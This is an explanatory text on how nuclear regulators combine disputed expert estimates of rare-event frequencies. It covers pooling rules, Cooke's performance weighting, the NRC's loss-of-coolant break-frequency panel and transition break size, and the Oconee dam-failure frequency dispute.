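The most important American application is the 2012 model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, a Level 3 study. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that EPRI, DOE and the NRC spent four years on it. They used earthquake and geological data from 1568 to 2008 and tested the model at seven sites. The model replaced those industry and government had used since the late 1980s, and its developers expected it to give higher frequencies for a given strength of shaking.

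After the Fukushima accidents, the NRC asked plant owners to use the new model to reassess their sites. *Seismic Hazard Evaluations for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Munson, Ake and colleagues, 2021) documents the hazard at each one. A shared model prevents conflicts like the one in the 1980s, when the regulator and the industry each had its own. But it also removes a useful check, because the conflict between the two studies led Livermore to discover the problem with its questions.

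Switzerland used the most demanding level, Level 4, in PEGASOS, a study of the country's four nuclear plant sites that finished in 2004. Separate groups of experts assessed earthquake sources, ground motion and the effects of local soil. The estimated hazard was considerably higher than in earlier Swiss studies and very uncertain, so the plant owners paid for a second project to refine it. Even an expensive study that follows the full procedure may not settle a dispute.

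### Three experts and one limit

Analysts combine the experts' estimates into one using a formula called a pooling rule. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by the number of experts. The geometric mean multiplies n estimates and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back.

Suppose three experts estimate an accident frequency at 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and the limit is 1 in 10,000:

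| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | (0.0000001 × 0.00001 × 0.001)^(1/3) | 1 in 100,000 | Pass |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.0000001 + 0.00001 + 0.001) / 3 | 3.4 in 10,000 | Fail |

Both rows use the same expert estimates, but the results differ by a factor of 34. The highest estimate accounts for 99 per cent of the arithmetic mean. If the lowest estimate were 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall tenfold.

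A single expert can decide the result under either the arithmetic or the geometric mean. Suppose there are three experts, and the plant fails if their combined estimate is above 1 in 10,000. Under the arithmetic mean, any expert who gives a frequency above 3 in 10,000 makes the plant fail, whatever the others say. Under the geometric mean, one very low estimate can make the plant pass. If two experts say 1 in 1,000, a third who says anything below 1 in a million makes it pass. An estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

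The geometric mean makes sense if the experts are all estimating the same frequency and make independent errors, with each estimate as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates then tends to cancel the errors. The arithmetic mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right, because it then gives the expected frequency and the cost-benefit argument from the previous section applies.

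Experts on rare accidents usually share much of their data and disagree about which model to trust, so their errors are unlikely to cancel so neatly. This favours the arithmetic mean for safety decisions, provided that it is reasonable to give the highest estimate a one in three chance of being right. The NRC faced the same choice when it combined its experts' pipe-break estimates.

### Pooling whole distributions

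Experts usually give a distribution rather than a single number. Mixture pooling, also called a linear pool, takes a weighted average of these distributions:

p(λ) = w₁p₁(λ) + w₂p₂(λ) + … + wₙpₙ(λ)

Here pᵢ(λ) is expert i's distribution for the frequency λ, and the weights wᵢ add to 1. The mean of the mixture is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' means, but its median can be much lower. The Yucca Mountain analysts used this rule.

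Analysts can also pool distributions geometrically, by raising each to the power of its weight, multiplying them together and rescaling the result so that the total probability is 1. Suppose the three experts' estimates are now the medians of lognormal distributions, each with an error factor of 10:

| | Equal-weight mixture | Equal-weight geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
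| Mean | 9 in 10,000 | 2.7 in 100,000 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 2.3 in 100 million to 4.3 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the frequency is above 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 5% |

The geometric pool is no wider than any single expert's distribution, so it does not show the disagreement between the experts. Its 90 per cent range excludes the highest and lowest of the experts' best estimates. The mixture keeps the disagreement, including the one-in-three chance that the plant exceeds the limit. This is a strong reason to use a mixture when a regulator wants to know how uncertain the frequency is.

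But the regulator would still have to choose which statistic to use, because the plant meets the limit if judged by the mixture's median but exceeds it by a factor of nine if judged by the mean.

### Weighting experts by their test results

Weighting experts equally assumes they are equally reliable. The main alternative is the Classical Model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Cooke sets out the method in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (2016).

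The analyst asks questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If the expert judges uncertainty well, 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 per cent between it and the median, 45 per cent between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5 per cent above the 95th.

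The analyst compares the observed shares, s, with these expected shares, p, over N questions:

2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

A larger value means a worse match. The expert's accuracy score is approximately the probability that someone whose percentiles were correct would do at least this badly by chance, according to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts who each answer ten questions:

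| | Answers below the 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above the 95th percentile | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B is overconfident. Six of the ten answers lie outside ranges that should contain nine.

An expert could also get a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score that rewards narrow ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the test questions, then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Accuracy scores vary far more than information scores, so accuracy largely determines the weights. If A and B had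 the same information score and both passed the cut-off, A would have about 300 times B's weight.

Cooke wants experts who already judge uncertainty well and do not need to learn from the exercise. The SSHAC committee instead expects experts to learn from each other, and its process is meant to improve their judgements before combining them.

### Does performance weighting work?

Cooke lists combined scores for 21 older studies, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in all of them. The comparison favors performance weights, though, because analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Cross-validation is fairer because analysts set the weights with some of the questions and test them on the rest.

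Cooke gives cross-validation results for two cases in detail. In one, performance weights scored higher than equal weights, 0.072 to 0.046. In the other, about the volcano Vesuvius, equal weights scored higher, 0.380 to 0.231. Two cases can't settle which weighting is better, and researchers also disagree about the calculations. Cooke reports that the scores Lin and Cheng published from an earlier cross-validation often differ greatly from the original ones, and that another group's program contained errors.

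His data give clearer evidence against another rule, harmonic pooling, which produces narrower distributions than an equal-weight mixture. In 18 of 33 studies since 2006, its ranges matched the true answers so poorly that a standard statistical test would reject them.

Supporters of the SSHAC process can reply that an expert's test score is a poor measure of how good their arguments are. Budnitz and colleagues prefer to give every evaluator the same data, have them challenge each other's reasoning, and use unequal weights only in rare cases. A performance-weighted study can give an expert with a good score no weight if a smaller group already produces the best combined result. Cooke does not regard this as rejecting the expert, but it would be hard to explain to a regulator who found that expert's reasoning convincing.

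However, discussion can make experts agree more without making them more accurate, and the SSHAC process has no direct test for this. Analysts could use test questions to check whether a panel is overconfident, even when its members all agree, and still give the experts equal weights.

Neither approach has a direct way to check its answers about very rare accidents. Cooke's list of applications includes a joint NRC and European Commission project on the consequences of nuclear accidents, such as how radioactive material spreads through the air. Researchers can measure how a harmless tracer spreads and use the results as test questions. They have no comparable measurements for an earthquake expected once in a million years, so test questions about earthquakes have to cover more common ones. An expert may estimate the frequency of moderate earthquakes very well and still be badly wrong about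 the largest ones.

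## What happened when experts disputed the frequency of large pipe breaks?

In the early 2000s the NRC wanted to relax a rule about pipe breaks, so it needed to know how often large pipes break. The rule, 10 CFR 50.46, requires the owner of a water-cooled reactor to show that the emergency cooling system can handle breaks of every size. The largest is a sudden, complete break of the biggest pipe in the reactor's cooling system, with water pouring out of both ends. This "double-ended guillotine break" generally places the heaviest demands on the emergency system, though engineers widely regard it as extremely unlikely.

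The NRC planned an alternative rule with a smaller dividing line, called the transition break size. Owners would analyse breaks up to that size as strictly as before. For larger breaks, they would still have to show that the plant could cool its core, but under looser criteria.

To choose the dividing line, the NRC needed a frequency for each size of break. The 1999 estimates by Poloski and colleagues grouped together all breaks wider than 6 inches and left out some kinds of damage that plants had since discovered. The NRC therefore turned to the panel of twelve specialists described earlier. Tregoning, Abramson and Scott reported the results in the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008).

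### How the panel worked

The NRC rehearsed the exercise with its own staff in 2002. At the panel's first meeting, the members broke the problem into smaller questions, such as which pipes, materials and kinds of damage matter most. They also practised giving numerical estimates and discussed the biases that commonly distort them.

The panel then defined "base cases", each a specific pipe under specific conditions. One was the 30-inch pipe that carries hot water out of a pressurised-water reactor. Another was the 10-inch surge line, which connects that pipe to the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. A few panellists calculated break frequencies for the base cases, either from operating experience or with fracture mechanics. Every panellist then reviewed these calculations and chose one approach as an anchor, with many choosing operating experience.

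For most of the remaining questions, panellists had to estimate ratios. Suppose the base case has a break frequency of 1 in a million per year (an invented figure). A panellist might judge that another pipe is three times as likely to break, with a low estimate of half as likely and a high estimate of thirty times as likely. These ratios give a middle estimate of 3 in a million per year, a low one of 5 in 10 million and a high one of 3 in 100,000. The panellist should think there is a 50 per cent chance that the true value is above the middle estimate, a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one, and a 5 per cent chance that it is below the low one.

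Ratios suit what these specialists know, since an engineer may have good reasons to think one weld is more likely to break than another without knowing how often either breaks. But if a base-case frequency is ten times too low, every estimate made by multiplying it by a ratio will also be ten times too low, even if the ratios are right.

Panellists worked out their answers at home, then each spent a day with a team that included engineers, an elicitation specialist and two note-takers, to whom they had to explain their reasoning. They could skip questions outside their expertise, and several answered for only one type of reactor. They refined their answers after the interviews. At a final meeting, they saw the preliminary results and each other's reasons, and could revise their answers again.

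### From answers to distributions

The analysts treated each panellist's low, middle and high values as the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of a distribution. The high value was often further from the middle than the low one, so they used a "split" lognormal, which has a different width on each side of the median:

σ below the median = ln(median / 5th percentile) / 1.645

σ above the median = ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645

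To calculate the mean, they cut off the upper tail at the 99.9th percentile, which matters for very uncertain estimates. In an ordinary lognormal distribution with an error factor of 100, the mean is 50 times the median, but the top 0.1 per cent of the distribution contributes about 39 per cent of that mean. Removing it lowers the mean to about 31 times the median. The NRC considered the resulting means reasonably conservative compared with the other distributions it tried.

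Next, the analysts added up the contributions from all the pipes and other components. They assumed that if one contribution was high in its range, all the others were too. This let them add the percentiles directly, which generally isn't valid otherwise. The assumption gives higher 95th percentiles than treating the contributions as independent, but doesn't change the means.

The last adjustment was for overconfidence, because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The analysts widened only the ranges that were relatively narrow compared with those of other panellists. They also tried widening every panellist's range, but this could raise the means and 95th percentiles by amounts they considered unsupportable.

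Correcting for overconfidence can change the answer more than most new evidence would. Suppose a panellist gives an error factor of 10, but ranges like these contain the true value only half the time instead of 90 per cent. The corrected error factor is about 275, and the mean becomes about fifty times larger, even with the upper tail cut off. Correcting only the narrowest ranges was a compromise, since the panellists with wider ranges may have been overconfident too.

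### What the panel estimated

The table gives some of the group's estimates for plants with about 25 years of operation. Frequencies are breaks per billion years at one plant, and sizes are the diameters of equivalent round openings.

| Reactor type | Break wider than | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised-water | 3 inches | 210 | 3,400 | 16,000 | 61,000 |
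| Pressurised-water | 7 inches | 14 | 310 | 1,600 | 6,100 |
| Pressurised-water | 14 inches | 0.41 | 12 | 200 | 580 |
| Pressurised-water | 31 inches | 0.035 | 1.2 | 29 | 81 |
| Boiling-water | 7 inches | 86 | 2,200 | 7,300 | 29,000 |
| Boiling-water | 18 inches | 7.7 | 290 | 1,500 | 5,900 |
| Boiling-water | 41 inches | 0.0063 | 0.29 | 6.3 | 18 |

The mean frequency of the largest break at a pressurised-water reactor is about one in 34 million years, which is 24 times the median. For breaks wider than 3 inches, the mean is about five times the median. The ratio is higher for the largest break because the panellists were less certain about larger pipes.

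These percentiles understate how much the panel disagreed. Each is the geometric mean of the panellists' percentiles, so the gap between the 5th and the 95th shows how uncertain a typical panellist was.

The NRC showed the disagreement separately, as 95 per cent confidence intervals around the group's estimates. Some intervals spanned three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000. If nine panellists had answered, the standard deviation of their estimates would be almost two orders of magnitude for an interval that wide, so two panellists one standard deviation above and below the group's estimate would differ by a factor of about 8,000.

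Yet the panellists mostly agreed about how pipes fail. Almost all thought pipes were most likely to fail at welds, because welding leaves stresses and sometimes defects in the metal. Most thought that a small pipe is more likely to break completely than a large pipe is to develop a hole of the same size. Many expected ageing to have the most effect on pipes 6 to 14 inches wide, which are numerous, get less attention than the largest pipes and are harder to replace than the smallest. They also agreed on the main kinds of cracking and expected plants to bring them under control. Their frequency estimates still differed, because none of this establishes how often a crack in a large pipe would escape notice and grow into a break.

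Only the estimates for the smallest breaks could be compared with operating experience. For boiling-water reactors, the group's mean estimate for small breaks was 6.5 in 10,000 per year, against 5.5 in 10,000 from reported events. For pressurised-water reactors, the small-break estimate was higher than the rate from reported events because of the new corrosion cracking described earlier.

The panel's estimates for large breaks were lower than those of Poloski and colleagues, but by less than a factor of three. The NRC found this agreement "somewhat surprising" because the methods differed so much, although the panellists already knew the earlier estimates. For medium breaks, the panel's figures were about 4 times higher than the earlier ones for boiling-water reactors and 20 times higher for pressurised-water reactors, partly because of concerns about cracking and ageing. So the panel was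 willing to depart from earlier figures when it saw a physical reason.

The panel's estimates also left out breaks caused by large earthquakes, dropped loads, severe water hammer (a pressure surge that can shake a pipe violently) and valves that stick open. The interviewers did ask about earthquakes, but few panellists answered and their answers were inconsistent, so the analysts did not use them. According to Greene (2005), in *Public Workshop on "Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process"*, the panellists did not consider increases in reactor power either, because they lacked a technical basis for judging the effect. This omission matters because owners could use the new rule to support changes to their plants, and a power increase can make pipes hotter and the water in them flow faster.

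### The argument over the geometric mean

Tregoning and colleagues tested how much each of their choices affected the results, and found that the rule for combining the experts' estimates mattered most. They used the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean and the mixture both gave significantly higher means and 95th percentiles.

An invented example with a spread like the panel's shows how far apart the three rules can be. Nine panellists give median frequencies from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a million per year, each about three times the one before, and all have an error factor of 10:

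| Pooling rule | Mean per year | 95th percentile per year |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the panellists' values | 2.7 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Arithmetic mean of the panellists' values | 4.3 in 10 million | 1.6 in a million |
| Mixture of the panellists' distributions | 4.3 in 10 million | 1.9 in a million |

The confidence interval around the geometric mean in this example spans a factor of about 130, so the panel's widest disagreements were larger still.

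NRC staff explained at a public workshop in November 2005 that they had chosen the geometric mean so that one panellist's extremely high or low estimate would not dominate the result. It was also close to the median of the panellists' estimates, which suited the study's aim of finding a kind of group consensus. It agreed fairly well with operating experience too, though that experience can be used to check only the estimates for small breaks.

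The staff acknowledged at the workshop that the pooling rule had drawn the most comments and seemed to be the most controversial part of the study. Two outside statistical reviewers, Corwin Atwood and Alan Brothers, had examined the method and suggested further sensitivity studies. Larry Hochreiter, a professor of nuclear engineering at Pennsylvania State University and a critic of the proposed rule, had sent the NRC his own reports on break frequencies. The staff replied that nothing in his reports invalidated the panel's approach or conclusions.

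The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) instead criticised the study's lack of firm recommendations. Tregoning and colleagues gave results for several pooling rules but did not recommend any one set for general use. The staff answered that the right choice depends on the application and that there is no standard way to analyse expert opinion. Tregoning and colleagues kept this position in the final version, conceding that users would have more work to do but arguing that users were best placed to judge which results to use.

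The staff's position is reasonable in principle. The geometric mean shows what a typical specialist believes, while weighing the cost of a safety measure requires the expected frequency, which the arithmetic mean or the mixture gives. However, the users include plant owners, who benefit from low estimates, so leaving the choice to users encourages owners to pick the method that gives the lowest one.

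In practice, the geometric mean became a default. When Eide and colleagues prepared frequencies for the NRC's own plant risk models, they reported the panel's mean for breaks wider than 14 inches as 2 in 10 million, the geometric-mean figure. If each expert is equally likely to be right, that figure is lower than the expected frequency and the risk models understate the contribution of large breaks.

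### Choosing the break size

For the rule itself, the NRC did not rely on the geometric mean alone. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule issued in July 2026, explains that staff looked for the size at which the frequency of larger breaks falls to 1 in 100,000 per year (10,000 in the units of the table above). They used the 95th percentile rather than the mean and arrived at 6 to 10 inches for pressurised-water reactors and 13 to 20 inches for boiling-water reactors.

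The lower ends of these ranges match the geometric-mean results. Interpolating between the table's rows on a logarithmic scale puts the 95th percentile at 1 in 100,000 for breaks of about 6 inches in a pressurised-water reactor and 13 inches in a boiling-water reactor. Using the mean instead would have given sizes of about 3.5 and 6 inches.

The upper ends allow for higher frequencies. By the same interpolation, a pressurised-water reactor would need a 10-inch dividing line if the true 95th percentile were five or six times higher than the one in the table. For a boiling-water reactor, a 20-inch line allows for a 95th percentile three to four times higher. The break size changes much less than the frequency because breaks become rarer so quickly as size increases. A large disagreement about frequencies can therefore lead to a manageable disagreement about which pipe size to choose.

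Staff then considered the causes that the panel had left out. Stuck valves and failed seals are more common than pipe breaks, but they leave openings smaller than the dividing line. A dropped load could break a pipe, but owners rarely move heavy loads near the pipes while the reactor is running. The NRC calculated that a very rare earthquake would make a pipe fail only if the pipe already had a crack about 30 per cent of the way through its wall and 145 degrees around it, and judged cracks that large sufficiently unlikely. An earthquake could also break a pipe indirectly, by toppling the heavy equipment attached to it. The NRC studied this at two plants and put the frequency of such breaks at around 1 in a million per year, but warned that other plants could differ.

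Finally, staff looked at the pipes that plants actually have. In a pressurised-water reactor, the main loop pipes are about 30 inches wide. The largest pipes connected to them, such as the surge line, usually have inside diameters of 10 to 11 inches and much thinner walls. Staff set the dividing line at the largest of these connected pipes. The 95th-percentile frequency of breaks wider than that is between 1 and 2 in a million per year, at least five times lower than the criterion. For boiling-water reactors, they chose the larger of the feedwater line and the line used to remove heat after shutdown. These lines are typically 18 to 24 inches wide.

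The choice still greatly changed what owners would have to analyse strictly. A clean break of a 30-inch pipe leaves two open ends, which together have about 15 times the area of a single 11-inch opening. The NRC proposed to count only one end of the smaller pipe because the panellists had estimated frequencies for single openings. It also considered a smaller dividing size for the cooler pipes that return water to a pressurised-water reactor, where cracks should grow more slowly, but dropped the idea because the panel's answers weren't detailed enough to show how much the frequencies differed.

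### The return of the rule

NRC staff presented these break sizes to the commissioners in a 2010 paper, but the rule never took effect. In 2026, the standard design analysis still included the double-ended break of the largest pipe.

The idea returned because utilities want to use fuel with more than 5 per cent uranium-235 and keep it in the reactor for longer. After long use, fuel pellets can crumble during a loss-of-coolant accident, and fragments may escape if the metal tube around them bursts. The NRC has held since 1973 that the pellets should stay inside their tubes. Its new proposal brings back the transition break size and could let owners show that escaped fragments would remain cool enough to be safe.

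The NRC first had to decide whether estimates from 2003 still held. In February 2025, Sallaberry and colleagues reported two checks. The first used a newer fracture program, xLPR, to simulate four of the panel's base-case pipes. The results fell within or below the range of the old base-case results. A few simulated surge lines broke, with the first small break at around 35 years and the first medium and large breaks at around 75. Simulations of the 30-inch pipe produced no breaks, even with the weld stresses of a pipe that cracked and leaked in 2000 at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina.

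The new results fall within the old range, which is reassuring but not a demanding test because the range is wide. The new program also used many of the same assumptions about the base cases, so any mistake in them would affect both sets of results.

The second check used operating experience from 2005 to mid-2024. It lowered the estimated frequencies of the three largest categories of break, which start at about 7 inches, by at least a factor of ten. Sallaberry and colleagues attribute the fall to better water chemistry, more inspections, stronger materials, and treatments that reduce stress in welds.

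That reduction is evidence that fewer cracks and leaks are occurring. It provides little evidence about how often a crack leads to a break, because the analysts derived that probability from the panel's original estimates. If the panel had underestimated the chance that a crack becomes a large break by a factor of 100, the new estimates would contain the same error.

Bengt Lydell, who co-wrote the 2025 study, had also been on the original panel and had calculated some of its base cases. The NRC also consulted two participants from the original study, who confirmed that its estimates were conservative for present-day plants. These participants know the subject well, but they are not independent judges of their own earlier work. The NRC separately asked its own specialists to look for overlooked causes of large breaks, and they found no general problem that undermined the break sizes.

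Under the proposal, each owner would have to show that the transition break size applies to its plant and still applies after later changes, such as a power increase. Owners would also have to assess indirect earthquake damage using current hazard estimates, which have changed noticeably at some sites since the original study. The proposed sizes would not automatically apply to newer designs, such as Westinghouse's AP1000, because the panel never considered them.

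Owners would also have to keep inspecting a sample of welds in the largest pipes. The panel assumed plants would keep inspecting pipes about as often as before, usually once every ten years. The industry is now trying to use risk estimates to justify fewer inspections, and the NRC says it does not know how much that would raise the frequency of breaks. Without a separate inspection requirement, owners could use a low estimate to help justify dropping the inspections that had made it low.

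The NRC has merged the fuel proposal into its larger licensing overhaul and, as of February, planned to publish the final rule on 23 November 2026, according to its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). The proposed version came out on 1 July, more than two months behind that schedule. NRC chairman Ho Nieh then expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC has completed a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the president's 2025 order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The transition break size was therefore still a proposal when that rule came out, more than twenty years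 after the panel gave its estimates.

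## When do regulators use a conservative bound instead of a best estimate?

The NRC normally compares a mean estimate with its goals, but it based the transition break size on 95th percentiles and then allowed for even higher frequencies. Regulators often depart from best estimates when experts dispute a frequency. Engineers call all such departures "conservative", but the word covers several different practices, each of which works only if the regulator knows certain things.

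### Screening out an event

Analysts screen out an event when even a pessimistic estimate of its risk is too small to matter. In Drouin and colleagues' procedure, analysts look first for qualitative reasons to leave a hazard out of the PRA, then for quantitative ones.

Suppose experts disagree about how often a large aircraft will hit a plant's safety buildings. Their estimates run from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million per year, and they put the chance that a hit damages the core at between 1 and 10 per cent. (These estimates are invented.) The most pessimistic combination is 10 per cent of 1 in 10 million, or 1 in 100 million per year. That is 10,000 times lower than the NRC's core damage figure of 1 in 10,000 per year. Even if every hit damaged the core, the result would be 1,000 times lower than the NRC's figure. The regulator therefore doesn't need to resolve the experts' thousandfold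 disagreement about how often aircraft will hit.

To screen out a hazard, analysts only need to be confident in the upper end of its frequency range. They also need to keep a running total of the contributions from screened hazards, because a hundred hazards that each contribute 1 in a million add up to the whole core damage figure.

A worst-case calculation can be a poor substitute for a pessimistic frequency estimate. In 2011 NRC staff warned that owners who use worst-case scenarios to rule out floods may miss combinations of milder events that happen more often. For example, a dam that can hold back the water from the largest conceivable storm may still overflow in an ordinary one if a spillway gate jams.

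### Bounding an event that is too costly to model

Bounding keeps an event in the PRA but replaces part of the model with a pessimistic assumption. Suppose a burst pipe floods a plant's basement once in 100,000 years. A realistic analysis would need the depth of water in each room, the height of every motor and cable, and the chance that an operator closes a valve in time. An analyst can instead assume that every such flood damages the core, which gives a CDF contribution of 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of the NRC's figure. If the plant's total CDF is still acceptable with that contribution included, the analyst doesn't need the detailed model.

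The analyst has to know that the assumption is pessimistic for the decision at hand, because a bound on the total risk may not be a bound on a change in risk. Suppose a watertight door stops nine in ten of these floods, so the true contribution is 1 in a million. If the owner asks to remove the door, the bounded model shows no increase, because it already assumes that every flood damages the core. The real increase is 9 in a million, enough to move the request out of the NRC's most lenient range.

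### The dispute over fire risk

Pessimistic assumptions also multiply. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of five independent inputs, each with a lognormal distribution and an error factor of 3. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile of every input gets an estimate 243 (3⁵) times the product's median. The product's 95th percentile is only about 12 times its median, and its mean is about 3 times its median. There is roughly a 1 in 8,500 chance that the true value is at least as high as the analyst's estimate.

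American analysts have debated this mainly for fire PRAs, which estimate how often fires start in each part of a plant, how hot they burn, and which cables and equipment they damage. In 2005 the NRC and EPRI published a joint method that used pessimistic values at several steps where data were scarce. Plant owners needed fire PRAs to switch to NFPA 805, a more risk-based fire standard. Industry analysts complained that the method predicted more damaging fires than plants had experienced and made fire look like the main danger at plants where it might not be.

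The complaint matters because owners use PRAs to decide what to fix. Suppose a plant's true CDF is 1 in 100,000 from fires and 2 in 100,000 from floods, but pessimistic inputs raise the fire figure to 5 in 100,000. The owner can afford to halve either the fire risk or the flood risk. An owner who relies on the PRA would choose fires, and would prevent half as many accidents as by choosing floods.

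Defenders of pessimistic inputs reply that severe fires are so rare that a short record can understate them. In 1975 a worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment. Plant owners could also replace pessimistic inputs with better-supported ones, and the NRC and EPRI have since revised several inputs using new tests and data. These points justify pessimism as a starting point, especially for screening. They are a weaker defence of using the results to rank hazards, because a ranking is fair only if analysts are about equally pessimistic about every hazard in it.

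### Designing for a stated hazard, with margin

Regulators often require a plant to withstand earthquakes, floods and storms of a stated severity. The British regulator generally expects designers to plan for natural hazards with a conservatively estimated frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. This expectation is separate from the UK's numerical risk targets. The regulator also expects designers to check for cliff-edge effects, where a slightly more severe event would have much worse consequences.

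As with the transition break size, this turns a large disagreement about frequency into a smaller one about size. If floods become ten times rarer for each extra half-metre of depth, two experts whose frequencies differ by a factor of a thousand disagree by only 1.5 metres about the depth of the 1-in-10,000 flood, and the owner could settle the dispute by building a somewhat higher wall.

This method works only if experts know roughly how severe the hazard is at 1 in 10,000 per year, and know that severity grows gradually as events become rarer. That frequency is closer to the historical record than the frequencies in many PRA disputes. The method doesn't work if the next rarer event is of a different kind. For example, a wall designed for river floods with a metre to spare may be useless if a dam upstream fails.

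### Defence in depth

Defence in depth limits the harm from a wrong frequency estimate. Suppose three barriers fail independently, each on 1 demand in 100. All three then fail together on 1 demand in a million. If analysts expect an initiating event once in 100,000 years but it actually happens once in 100 years, the accident would still occur only once in 100 million years.

The regulator has to know that nothing can disable all three barriers at once. If the initiating event disables all of them 1 time in 1,000, the chance that they all fail when it occurs is about 1 in 1,000, and improving the individual barriers hardly helps. Estimating that shared chance can be as hard as estimating how often the event occurs. Engineers therefore try to put the barriers in separate locations and give them separate power supplies and different types of equipment.

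### Practical elimination

Some European regulators require designers to "practically eliminate" the worst releases, either by making them physically impossible or by showing with a high level of confidence that they are extremely unlikely. According to a survey by Gordon and colleagues, the Netherlands applies this requirement to large early releases from new plants. Finland applies it to early releases that would require measures to protect the public. France applies it to accident sequences that lead to large early releases, and also to fuel damage in the pools where plants store used fuel. The survey gives no frequency for any of these requirements.

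A physical argument avoids the frequency dispute, but it has to cover every route to the release. For example, many boiling-water reactors fill the containment with nitrogen so that hydrogen from damaged fuel can't burn. The damaged reactors at Fukushima had this protection, but hydrogen leaked out of the containments and exploded in the reactor buildings around them.

The alternative, requiring high confidence in a very low frequency, makes the dispute harder to resolve. If a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a release happens less than once in 10 million years, and the uncertainty is lognormal with an error factor of 10, the median has to be below once in 100 million years. With an error factor of 100, it has to be below once in a billion years. Disagreement among experts also makes the target harder for the designer to meet. If the regulator gives a 10 per cent weight to an expert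 who is sure the frequency is once in 100,000 years, confidence can't reach 95 per cent, however low the other experts' estimates are.

### The dam above Oconee

Duke Energy owns the three pressurised-water reactors at Oconee. They stand about 12 miles downstream of Jocassee Dam, a 385-foot embankment of earth and rock that Duke built at about the same time as the plant. A smaller dam, Keowee, lies between Jocassee and the reactors. Its hydroelectric generators supply the plant's emergency power, which most American plants get from diesel generators.

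If the normal safety systems fail, the operators can fall back on the Standby Shutdown Facility, a building with its own diesel generator and enough pumps for all three reactors. Mitman (2021), in *NRC Relicensing Crisis at Oconee Nuclear Station*, describes how Duke tried to protect it from floods. In 1983 Duke calculated that a failure of Jocassee Dam would put 4.71 feet of water around the plant, and it built walls about 5 feet high around the building's entrances. In 1992 it prepared another study for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the dam. This one put the depth at 12.5 to 16.8 feet. (Jeffrey Mitman worked on the case as an NRC risk analyst, and wrote his report after retiring, for two groups that opposed renewing the plant's licences.)

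The NRC had expressed concern about dam failure in 1977, long before it acted, according to ENR's *Duke Devising Contingency Shutdown Plan for Oconee Unit*. A 1994 inspection report recorded Duke's promise to address the issue, but the matter lapsed. A year later, Duke said the threat was lower than it had previously believed.

Duke's frequency came from a PRA of Oconee that it published in 1984 with the industry's Nuclear Safety Analysis Center. Analysts there had compiled failures of similar dams and calculated median frequencies of 1.4 to 2.3 in 100,000 per year, depending on the period they counted. By 1995 Duke was using 1.3 in 100,000. It calculated that dam failure contributed 7 in a million to the plant's CDF, well below the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000.

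When Duke applied to renew Oconee's licences in 1998, it considered raising the walls to 10 feet. Using the low frequency, it concluded that the benefit would not justify the cost, and NRC staff agreed. A 10-foot wall would not have kept out the flood in the 1992 study, but a frequency twenty times higher would have made the benefit of any effective measure about twenty times larger.

A 1987 NRC report on external hazards cited the Oconee study as the source of a bounding value for dam failure. According to the NRC, owners of other plants then relied on the study, directly or indirectly, and most of their assessments screened out dam failures. They treated a best estimate for one dam, which left out some causes of failure, as a pessimistic figure for any dam.

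### Why the two frequencies differed

The NRC found the problem almost by accident. In 2006 its inspectors faulted Duke for leaving an opening in the flood protection of the Standby Shutdown Facility. Duke appealed twice, and during the second appeal the staff recalculated the dam-failure frequency, Ake reports. They got 1.8 in 10,000 per year, about fourteen times Duke's figure. Later counts gave similar results:

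| Estimate | Evidence | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Oconee PRA, 1984 | Similar dams up to 1981, with several causes of failure left out | 1.4 to 2.3 in 100,000 |
| Duke, 1995 | A slight revision of the 1984 figures | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| NRC staff, 2009 | 25 failures in about 133,000 dam-years, rockfill and earthen dams | 2 in 10,000 |
| NRC staff, 2010 | 6 failures in 21,490 dam-years, rockfill dams | 2.8 in 10,000 |

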